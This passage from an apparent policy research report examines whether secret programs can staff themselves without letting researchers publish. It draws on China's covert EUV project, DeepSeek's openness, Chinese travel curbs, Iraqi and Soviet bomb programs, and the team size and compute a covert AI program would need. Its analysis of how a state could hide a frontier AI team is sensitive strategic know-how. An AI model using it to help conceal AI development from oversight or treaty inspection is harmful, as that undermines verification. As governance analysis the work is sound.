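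The companies can also publish what an internal model produces. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Mathematicians at these companies can become famous for results found with a secret model, but the engineers who trained the model still cannot publish their methods.

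## China's secret lithography project and its openly publishing AI laboratories

American AI companies hide how they train their strongest models, but their researchers can still tell people where they work. Engineers on a secret chip-tool project in the Chinese city of Shenzhen reportedly could not. In the same years DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, published papers on its methods and gave its models away. The Shenzhen project found capable staff while hiding everything, and DeepSeek attracted them partly by publishing. The comparison is loose because the Shenzhen project is building a machine, not doing AI research.

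### Who joined the Shenzhen project

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines use EUV light to print the tiny circuits of the most advanced chips, including those that train AI models. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has mastered the technology. Its machines cost about $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. The electronics company Huawei helps coordinate China's wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. Reuters relied mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities answered its questions.

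The team included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers and scientists from ASML. One veteran was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with a generous signing bonus. Inside the compound, he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names. A second source confirmed the false cards. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the recruits were building or that they were there.

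The secrecy was nearly total, but these recruits probably had less to lose from it than most researchers, because a retired engineer doesn't need papers to get the next job. ASML also restricts its EUV knowledge to selected employees, so the veterans had presumably spent years on work they could not publish. Some may have welcomed a false name because it made them harder to find and sue. They were still bound by ASML's confidentiality clauses, and in 2019 the company had won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets.

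The project also needed recent graduates. About 100 of them take apart components from EUV machines and older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and try to put them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component successfully gets a bonus. These graduates are giving up the chance to publish early in their careers, a loss that Szilard wanted to compensate young physicists for in 1940. But copying another company's machine produces little that a journal would print, so they may lose less from a publication ban than a young AI researcher with a new idea would.

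Staff on Huawei's own chip teams often sleep at work and are not allowed to go home during the working week. Those with more sensitive tasks also have limited access to phones. Managers keep the teams apart, so few employees know the scope of the effort. Reuters describes these rules as Huawei's, and it is not clear whether they apply to the ASML veterans in Shenzhen.

### What the signing bonuses paid for

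The ASML recruits came through a national drive, launched in 2019, to bring home semiconductor experts working abroad. Recruits were offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help buying a home, according to government policy documents that Reuters reviewed. For an engineer who earned 1 million yuan a year and stayed for five years, the bonus would add 60% to 100% to that salary, two to three times the 31% implied by Stern's best-known estimate.

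The bonuses also paid people to move across the world and bring rare knowledge with them, and the same recruitment drive covered jobs that were not secret, so the bonuses were not just compensation for secrecy. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, joined a state optics institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. A patent names its inventors and describes the invention, so Lin's team got some public credit, and foreign observers could read about its work.

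Two people familiar with the recruitment told Reuters that China gave passports to some recruits who were naturalised citizens of other countries and let them keep their foreign ones, although it officially prohibits dual citizenship. For a recruit with children in the Netherlands, the right to return may have mattered more than the bonus.

Open institutions also made it easier for the project to hire for a laboratory that officially did not exist. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, which made the breakthrough that got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, was advertising on its website in March 2025 for lithography researchers with PhDs. It offered "uncapped" salaries, research grants of up to 4 million yuan and personal subsidies of 1 million yuan. A covert program with a public partner can advertise for specialists without mentioning what some of them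 will work on, which Los Alamos could not do.

### What the project had achieved

The Shenzhen team finished its prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and commercially available chips followed in 2019. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) judged that the prototype would change little in the near term, since China still could not make chips as good as Nvidia's.

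According to Reuters' sources, the prototype lags mainly because its builders cannot get optics like those made by Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, which takes months to make its mirrors. The builders salvage parts from old ASML machines and buy others second-hand through intermediaries. The sources do not mention a shortage of willing engineers, but they say that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. A few refusals could therefore have seriously damaged the project, but evidently enough people accepted. Nobody has reported how many turned the job down, or why.

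The secrecy partly failed. Within a year of the prototype's completion, two insiders described the project in detail and others confirmed parts of it, despite the aliases and isolated teams. Their motives are unknown, though they may have been proud of the machine, worried about it or unhappy with their employer. Nothing in the report suggests that they wanted to publish papers.

Later news concerns other parts of China's EUV effort. In October 2026 a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV tools but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, with problems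 of output power and stability still to be solved. Experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, according to Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026). Optics seem to be a problem for China in the older DUV technology too, since its leading DUV machine relies on Zeiss lenses, according to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026).

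None of this shows how far the Shenzhen prototype has come since December 2025, but the start-up's announcement illustrates a disadvantage of hiding it. Kim Hyung-joon, a materials scientist at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and that publicising a prototype can attract funding. The managers of a hidden project cannot publicise theirs, so they have to persuade a few senior officials in private, much as Vavilov had to write to Stalin.

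### Openness as a way to recruit

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs. Hedge funds like Renaissance prosper by hiding their methods, so Liang presumably knew the benefits of secrecy when he chose to publish DeepSeek's work. He explained the choice in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He argued that closed development gives a company only a temporary lead, and that its lasting advantage is a team that has learned to innovate. DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing papers and releasing models, he said, while engineers get "a great sense of accomplishment" when others build on their work. He added that openness earns the company respect and makes it culturally attractive. A Reuters profile, Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, renders this last point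 as "soft power".

Liang gave a different answer when the interviewer asked how such a quiet company stayed the first choice of people who build language models. He said DeepSeek attracted the best people by working on the hardest problems, and he did not mention publishing. A secret laboratory with enough computers could also offer work on those problems. But Liang added that China's top talent goes unrecognised because so little ambitious research happens there, which suggests he thought recognition mattered.

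DeepSeek also gave its researchers unusual freedom. In 2024 anyone on the team could use its computing cluster without approval. One of its best-known inventions, a design that cuts the memory a model needs, began as a young researcher's personal interest, and the company then formed a team that spent months making it work. According to leaked minutes of an investor meeting, by July 2026 management was trying to limit compulsory tasks to half of working time and leave the rest for projects that researchers chose themselves (ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*). Royle (2026) reports in *Despite China’s 996 culture* that Liang also said his staff did no overtime and had no performance targets. As with Stern's biologists, it is hard to tell whether this freedom or permission to publish matters more to DeepSeek's researchers.

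The evidence on where DeepSeek's staff trained comes mostly from the company. Liang said in 2024 that the team behind its V2 model were "all local", with no returnees from overseas. He described them as mostly fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university. The Reuters profile also describes the staff as mainly graduates and PhD students. Neither source includes numbers, and Liang was describing only the team behind V2, a model that is now more than two years old.

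If he was right, DeepSeek hired people with far less experience than the Shenzhen project needed, since that project could not have copied ASML's machine without people who had spent years at ASML. ChinaTalk's editor says that a bright person in their twenties can advance AI algorithms without the long industrial experience that chipmaking requires. This helps a covert AI program recruit, because China has many more such graduates than ASML veterans, but it also hinders recruitment, because these graduates are at the age when public credit matters most.

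DeepSeek's staff still care about money, even though the company publishes its research. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Chinese article, reports that some people had left by early 2026, though there was no mass departure. Employees were asking what their shares were worth as rival companies went public. DeepSeek then raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, which set a value for those shares.

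DeepSeek is not open about everything, either. ChinaTalk cites an analyst's guess that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2024, when the company publicly acknowledged 10,000 of an older type. Liang was reportedly furious when minutes of the investor meeting leaked. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that, days after his remarks spread online, the company told prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round. Liang also discourages praise of individual researchers and presents the company's work as that of a team of "regular people". Its papers may therefore bring their writers less personal fame than comparable papers would at an American university.

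### Limits on travel

As far as these reports show, the Chinese government has not stopped DeepSeek from publishing, but it has begun to control some AI researchers' travel. For years it had restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. In 2025 it advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, though it did not forbid them to go. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their travel plans.

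By May 2026, selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not simply for their rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. While investigating Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, Chinese authorities had also barred two Manus founders from leaving China.

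In September Bloomberg reported, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Officials planned to add more people to the list over time. The rule was not a blanket travel ban, and it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone on the list.

A new regulation took effect on 15 September 2026, but it seems to be separate from the approval system for AI staff. According to Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), Article 4 lets ministries stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger national industrial or technological security. Under Article 6, they need not tell the person if doing so could affect national security. Two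 lawyers, Song and Guan, read Article 4 as requiring an actual violation, not just a particular occupation or employer. If they are right, the approval system must rest on some other authority or on informal pressure. But the political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define such offences vaguely, and that outsiders will learn how they use the rules only from actual cases.

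These exit controls are much milder than the Soviet ones. A DeepSeek researcher can presumably still resign, live in an ordinary city and publish under their own name. Liang's own argument could explain why the authorities restrict the travel of people whose methods anyone can download. If a company's real advantage is what its team has learned, a rival gains far more by hiring the team than by reading its papers. The authorities may have reached the same conclusion, though they have not published their reasoning.

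The travel controls could still hurt recruitment. Bloomberg warned that they might make it harder for Chinese AI firms to hire and keep people, and that engineers with global ambitions might go abroad earlier in their careers. Engineers can leave freely while they are unknown but may need permission once they have published a famous paper. Chinese researchers who already work abroad may also hesitate to return. Some of the semiconductor recruits had received two passports, and the government will have trouble attracting others with that offer while it bars a growing number of people from travelling.

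### Could the state make an open laboratory secret?

Some Chinese AI work is becoming less open. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship model Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. This puts Alibaba's engineers in much the same position as OpenAI's. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to withhold weights, so the decision is not evidence of state pressure.

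DeepSeek may stay open for longer. In 2024 Liang said it would not become closed. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that in July 2026 he told investors the company was likely to keep its most advanced models open. "Likely" is weaker than his 2024 statement, though it may only reflect the summary or translation. He also said in 2024 that he had no short-term plans to raise money, but changed his mind as circumstances changed.

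None of these reports describes a government plan to make an AI laboratory secret. The state would have several means of pressure if it wanted to do so. It controls whether key staff can travel. It also works closely on lithography with Huawei, which allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its AI chips, according to the leaked minutes. Ownership gives the state little influence by comparison. Its AI investment fund put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's funding round, about 2% of the total, while Liang put in 20 billion, according to a Chinese account that Sinocism (2026) translated.

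Money would not be much of an obstacle. Paying 500 researchers a signing bonus of 5 million yuan each, the upper figure for semiconductor experts, would cost 2.5 billion yuan, or 5% of what DeepSeek raised in one round. Some researchers would probably also accept secrecy out of patriotism. Liang spoke to investors of a "historic mission" to end China's dependence on foreign chips, although ChinaTalk's writers think he does not want to be a conspicuous part of a national program.

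The state's losses are harder to estimate. It would certainly lose income, because a laboratory that officially did not exist could not sell anything under its own name. DeepSeek sells access to its models, and Liang hoped for several hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. The state would also lose the help of outsiders who test and improve DeepSeek's published work, and the reputation that Liang says draws people to the company. The loss of reputation may be modest, since Liang ranked hard problems above openness when the interviewer asked him directly about recruitment.

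The loss of free discussion could matter more. The Shenzhen project's engineers know what machine they have to build because ASML has already built it, and their managers can divide the work into components and check each one. DeepSeek's researchers are looking for methods that nobody has found. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which Liang has not confirmed as authentic, quotes him as saying that exploratory research "needs ideas" more than computers, and that many people should be thinking about the same problem. Huawei's isolated teams would be badly suited to such research. But secrecy does not require isolated teams. Los Alamos and Renaissance both let their scientists talk freely among themselves, and the Chinese state could do the same if its security officials agreed.

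Ending publication at every laboratory would also reduce the supply of recruits. Liang expects the shortage of AI talent to pass because companies can train large numbers of people in two or three years. Students learn partly from published papers and from models they can download and examine. If the leading Chinese laboratories all stopped publishing, foreign work would remain available, but training would probably slow.

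The state could avoid most of these losses by hiding one team instead of a whole company. DeepSeek could go on publishing and selling its models while a small group kept its best results secret. The company already has a reason to build models for internal use. In the same transcript, Liang says the first purpose of its next models is to help DeepSeek's own researchers develop later versions. The hidden team's members would give up public credit, but they could recruit colleagues whose abilities they already knew, and they could all still list a respected employer on their résumés.

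## Pay, patriotism and coercion compared

An employer that forbids publishing can offer more money, appeal to patriotism, restrict people's freedom to leave, or give them credit that outsiders never see. Most secret programs have combined several of these, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. The table compares eight programs, including Iraq's failed secret attempt to build a nuclear bomb, which relied heavily on fear.

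| Program | What it hid | Whom it hired | Pay | Patriotism | Coercion | Credit in place of papers | Technical aim met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Existence, results and methods | Leading physicists, young scientists, soldiers | Previous salary, no premium | Strong | Military orders, for about two-fifths of Los Alamos staff | Weekly colloquium; some papers printed in 1946 | Yes, in 1945 |
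| Soviet weapons laboratories | Existence, results and methods | Top graduates, senior physicists | High, with housing and scarce goods | Strong in some, such as Sakharov | Job assignment and exit control | Secret prizes and degrees; Academy membership | Yes, in 1949 and 1953 |
| NSA and GCHQ | Results and methods | Mathematicians | Near university pay; £3,500 extra for half-secret posts | Moderate | None | Classified journals and prizes; late public credit for a few | Yes, though open research narrowed their lead |
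| Apple's AI research before December 2016 | Results and methods | AI researchers | No figures | None | None | None | Unclear |
| Renaissance Technologies | Trading methods | Accomplished scientists | Very high, with a share of profits | None | Non-compete agreements, deferred pay | Esteem of expert colleagues | Yes |
| Frontier AI companies | Training methods and some models | AI researchers and engineers | Very high | Little | Non-compete clauses at some | Famous products, public posts, papers on permitted subjects | Yes |
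| Shenzhen lithography project | Existence and staff identities | Retired ASML engineers, recent graduates | Large signing bonuses | Not documented | Not documented | None reported | Partly: a prototype, but no working chips by December 2025 |
| Iraq's bomb program, 1981–1991 | Existence, results and methods | Iraqi scientists, some trained abroad | Gifts such as cars | Strong after an Israeli attack | Prison and threats | None reported | No |

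A program's success depends on more than its staff. For example, spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, and the Shenzhen project's main problem is optics.

### Pay and patriotism

Pay has the advantage of speed, since a manager can raise an offer the same day, whereas a respected classified journal takes years to build. But a competitor can raise its offer just as quickly. In the surveys of PhD students, those who cared most about money wanted the least extra pay to give up publishing, and they are presumably also the most willing to leave for a better offer. Renaissance reduced this risk by letting its staff invest in a fund that no competitor could offer them. A secret program with no profits to share would have to keep matching outside offers.

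Money also cannot quickly buy expertise that a country lacks. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, notes that oil-rich Libya bought everything the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan had to sell, yet inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates. Libya had too few scientists of its own and hired foreigners, including many Egyptians. Some of the Egyptians went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt and apparently won better conditions, according to Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*.

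Libya could not appeal to the Egyptians' patriotism, which is the cheapest of these substitutes when it is available. Los Alamos recruited most of the people it approached without paying a premium for secrecy. But patriotism works only while people believe there is an emergency. Fermi wanted to publish in 1939 but withheld a crucial measurement in 1940, and Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb. Relying on patriotism also tends to limit recruitment to one country's citizens, though Fermi and Rotblat were foreigners who feared Germany as much as their hosts did.

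A foreign attack can create the necessary emergency. On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. A scholar cited by the Arms Control Association describes Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapons capability before the raid as "directionless and disorganized". Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. In *The Achilles Trap*, a history of Saddam Hussein's conflict with the United States, Coll (2024) reports that one Iraqi scientist compared losing the reactor to having a child murdered. Some of this anger was probably professional as well as patriotic, because the scientists had lost a machine they had expected to use for years.

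### Iraq's two prisoners

Iraq had already tried force on two of its leading nuclear scientists. In December 1979 the secret police arrested Hussain al-Shahristani at Tuwaitha because of his contacts with a banned Shia party. Coll reports that they tortured him for 22 days. His colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist, wrote to Saddam twice on his behalf, and in January 1980 the police arrested Jafar too.

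That summer Saddam's half-brother Barzan, who ran the intelligence service, asked each man to help build a bomb. Both protested that they knew nothing about such work. Jafar then decided to cooperate, and spent the next year under house arrest reading about uranium enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in a bomb. Shahristani kept refusing, even after Barzan told him that a person unwilling to serve his country did not deserve to live. Shahristani believed Saddam would use any bomb on Iraqis first. The guards eventually took him back to prison, where he was to serve a life sentence in solitary confinement.

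Jafar met Saddam in September 1981, after 21 months in detention, and then led the program. Barzan could make him read the books, but by Jafar's account, the Israeli raid made him want to build a bomb. He had reason to prefer that explanation, since patriotism is a more flattering motive than fear. Still, a physicist who only wanted to stay out of prison could have worked slowly for years without his guards noticing.

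Publishing played no part in either man's decision. Shahristani refused on moral grounds, and credit or freedom to publish would not have answered his objection.

### Hymans's argument about autonomy

Hymans argues that coercion damages the program itself, as well as failing to inspire people. All seven countries that launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one after 1970, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years. Six had failed, and Iran's case was still open. Hymans attributes most of this decline to rulers who overrode their scientists' professional judgement and tried to motivate them with greed and fear.

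In a reply to reviewers of his book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*), Hymans argues that respecting scientists' professional autonomy requires managers to give them ample resources, let them control how they work, and win their emotional commitment, most likely by appealing to national pride. He does not include permission to publish among these requirements. If Hymans is right, a covert program can ban publication entirely and still respect the norms that matter most for its success.

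Hymans's main example of bad management is Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. According to a review by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Kamel threw the Iraqi program into disorder from May 1987. He abruptly abandoned its electromagnetic method of enriching uranium in favour of fast-spinning centrifuges. Hymans recounts that Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, a costly rotor cracked on its first test.

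Fear made an expert give his boss a false estimate, which did harm before anyone touched the machine. A covert program is especially vulnerable to such errors because no outside scientist can correct them.

The dates fit Hymans's explanation less well. Gaurav Kampani, one of the reviewers, objects that Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they made little progress. An extract from Braut-Hegghammer's book in The Page 99 Test (2016) supports him. In April 1987, a month before Kamel's upheaval, Jafar reported that the program could not make the leap promised to Saddam two years earlier. The electromagnetic method still gave unreliable results in pilot trials.

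Kampani partly blames Jafar, who divided information among his staff, restricted contact between specialists and insisted on an unusual technical design over a proven one. Evidently, scientists can impose harmful compartmentalisation themselves, without a dictator requiring it. Kampani also notes that Iraq succeeded with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons under Saddam, which is hard to explain if his style of government was the main obstacle.

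Braut-Hegghammer offers a different explanation, that Saddam had left the state too weak to plan or review a complicated project. In her account, the scientists mostly ran the program without interference, repeatedly met to blame one another for delays, and told Saddam only what they wanted him to hear. Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did.

Sources disagree about whether the program was failing when the Gulf War ended it in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) found that Iraq had made significant progress, but found no indication that it had produced a weapon. Hymans thinks the program had already collapsed from within. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, and Jafar told Fox News that it was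 about three years away. The former inspector David Albright was more sceptical in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's 'Nuclear Mastermind' Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit*. He said Iraq needed more than 1,000 centrifuges to enrich its low-grade uranium, and Obeidi had planned 50.

The program lost time and money to Kamel's bullying, but the evidence does not show that bullying alone would have stopped it. Obeidi had a working prototype by 1991 and remained proud of it. He told the newspaper that it "never crossed my mind to take the other path and be a nobody," and he had found a kind of fame inside the secret program even though he feared Kamel, who ran it.

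### Why the Soviet program succeeded

Stalin's government was at least as frightening as Saddam's, but Matthew Fuhrmann, another of the reviewers, calls the Soviet project the second most efficient nuclear weapons program in history. Secret police watched its scientists constantly, according to the Nuclear Museum. After the first test in 1949, Beria is said to have based each person's honours on the punishment they would have received if the bomb had failed. In this story, told in PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators*, those he would have had shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour.

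Hymans replies that the Soviet physicists kept their autonomy inside the project, and quotes the historian David Holloway in support. The Independent reports, for example, that Yuli Khariton, one of the project's leading physicists, could telephone Beria and tell him not to exile a colleague because Khariton needed him. Jafar tried much the same thing for Shahristani and was arrested for it.

The two programs also differed in expertise and resources. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway stresses that the Soviet Union had built a strong community of physicists before the war, who could use what its spies stole. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in the Soviet project, compared with about 8,000 in Iraq's by Jafar's estimate. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for anything you like." Iraq had fewer experts and a much weaker industry, and might well have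 struggled even under a ruler who treated its scientists well.

By Holloway's figures, about 500,000 of those people mined or prospected for uranium or did construction work, and only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants. Many of the miners and builders were Gulag prisoners, according to *Stalin and the Bomb*, Lyons's review of Holloway's history. Force is most useful for such manual work, because a guard can see whether a prisoner is digging but not whether a physicist is thinking hard. The Soviet state could force Sakharov to join the hydrogen bomb project, but it depended on his curiosity and convictions for the new design.

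Frontier AI research relies mostly on people whose effort, unlike a miner's, is hard to observe. A government that conscripted AI researchers could check their results more easily than Barzan could check Jafar's reading, because it could test whether a model solves a problem. But managers could not tell from a poor result whether the researcher had held back or the idea had failed.

### Credit, hard problems and equipment

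Internal recognition works only if the people giving it can judge the work. Los Alamos and NSA had plenty of experts who could, but Williamson, at GCHQ, wanted help from someone who knew more number theory and didn't get it.

A ruler with no such experts can end up honouring a fraud. After the Second World War, the Argentine president Juan Perón put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of his nuclear program, and in 1951 he announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Hymans writes that Perón realised his mistake only when scientists around the world laughed. If Perón had kept the program secret, he might have kept paying and praising Richter for years.

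Managers can also promise credit later, as Breit did in 1940, but they rarely control whether that credit will be worth anything. Seaborg's plutonium letters kept their value because no competitor was publishing on fission in the meantime, a protection that frontier AI researchers don't have.

Interesting work is a more dependable reward, because researchers enjoy it immediately and outsiders don't have to know about it. The best evidence of its value is that Los Alamos had to offer extra pay for the unpopular tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946. Its staff already worked in secret, so the extra pay was probably compensation for boredom and inconvenience.

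A secret program's advantage is strongest when it has a problem or a machine that researchers cannot find elsewhere. The advantage disappears if an open competitor offers the same thing, as Google and Facebook did in Apple's case.

### Programs and people missing from the record

Historians know mostly about secret programs that succeeded or that somebody exposed. Governments that could not recruit enough scientists may have dropped their plans before leaving much of a record, so bans on publishing may look less harmful to secret programs than they are. Suppose ten governments plan secret programs, four give up for lack of scientists, and five of the other six succeed. A historian who knows only about those six will put the success rate at 83%, when the true figure is 50%.

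Hymans counts only states that "pursued" a bomb, not the larger group that merely "explored" one. He does this to hold leaders' commitment roughly constant, which is reasonable for his purpose, but some of the excluded states may have lost interest because their scientists were unwilling.

People who refused secret work are also mostly missing from the record, which again makes the constraint look weaker than it was. A mathematician who declines an interview at GCHQ, for example, leaves no public account of it. Sakharov's refusal of two invitations is known because he later became famous, and Shahristani's refusal is known because he escaped from Iraq and told his story abroad. Reports disagree about why Shahristani was imprisoned. Savill writes in *Iraqi scientist delivers testimony of terror* that Iraq imprisoned him because he had resigned over plans to turn the nuclear program to military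 use. Coll's later and more detailed account says the police arrested him over his religious and political contacts, months before anyone asked him for a bomb.

Other gaps in the evidence make secrecy look more damaging than it is. Outsiders cannot count the programs that remain hidden, which have presumably kept their staff quiet and reasonably content. Iraq hid most of its nuclear facilities until it lost a war and had to admit inspectors. Journalists also hear more from unhappy researchers than from satisfied ones, so press coverage probably exaggerates the resentment at Apple and DeepMind.

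Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. The most serious is probably the omission of programs that failed early, because a shortage of willing scientists would do the most damage before a program had properly begun.

### When a ban on publishing made a visible difference

Researchers' wish to publish had its clearest effects in Paris in 1939, at Apple before 2016, and in Carlini's departure from DeepMind in 2025. In each case the researchers were free to refuse, saw no emergency that justified silence, and knew or expected that others would publish similar work. Few of the physicists who went to Los Alamos in 1943, and hardly any of those in the Soviet Union, were in that position.

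None of the eight programs in the table stopped because its researchers wanted to publish. Employers changed the terms of employment instead. Apple began to allow papers, GCHQ paid mathematicians to spend half their time on open research, and Anthropic let Carlini publish on security while it kept its training methods secret. Joliot's refusal defeated an agreement to keep fission research secret, but no bomb program existed yet.

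Yugoslavia comes closest to being an exception. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a bomb after India's nuclear test in 1974, but by then much of the country's scientific talent had emigrated. According to the reviews that McAllister and colleagues published, Hymans traces this loss to Atoms for Peace, an American program that spread civilian nuclear knowledge and gave Yugoslav scientists a route abroad. He believes they left for Western Europe out of professional values. Kampani replies that they may just have wanted a better living. If Hymans is right, the attraction of open science helped stop a secret weapons program by drawing scientists away before Tito tried to recruit them.

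## How many people a covert AI program needs

A shortage of willing researchers can stop a program only if the program needs many of them. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos needed thousands of people, and the Soviet bomb project needed many more. AI research has needed far fewer people, and AI systems now do part of it. A covert program might therefore find enough staff among the minority of researchers who don't mind giving up publication.

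### The pool and the team

Estimates of how many people matter to frontier AI depend on whom one counts. Scher gives a range from thousands, for the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Treaty inspectors might want to watch that many people, but a covert program would need to hire only a small fraction of them.

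A treaty that made frontier AI research a crime would shrink the pool of researchers. Scher informally guesses that effort on this research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If 30,000 people do this work now and their number fell in proportion, 300 to 3,000 would remain. The law would probably do less to deter people from joining a secret program run by their own government, which would be unlikely to prosecute them.

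Teams that have built strong models are small compared with this pool. Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model lists 14 authors. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model lists about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 lists more than 500. Author lists are a rough guide, because they can omit people who kept the computers running and include others who helped only briefly. Still, they suggest that a program without much help from AI would need a few hundred people, so the figure of 500 researchers in the earlier wage calculation is plausible.

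### Computing power for new ideas

A small team also needs computers to test its ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 technical innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, such as better model designs and more efficient ways to train. For each one, Barnett estimated from the original paper how much hardware and total computation its inventors had used. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. One was the Transformer, whose inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight older chips.

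*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. Eight would therefore cost about $250,000, or three months' pay for a researcher who earns $1 million a year.

Small teams also borrow most of their ideas. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. A covert program could likewise use published work instead of hiring the people who produced it, but only while other researchers keep publishing.

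Barnett's figures cover the experiments in published papers but leave out a good deal of other computing, including earlier failed attempts and most later tests on larger models. They also exclude any innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. Computing requirements are also rising quickly. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price.

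Testing an idea at scale takes far more hardware than coming up with it. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations benefit small and large models differently, so a team with eight chips could not tell how much such an idea would help a frontier model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that fully training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, although some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. This would take about 40 years on eight chips and about two months on 2,000. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train a comparable model, Llama 3.1 405B.

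### What AI systems can already do

The evaluation organisation METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

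The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the 27-hour figure as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

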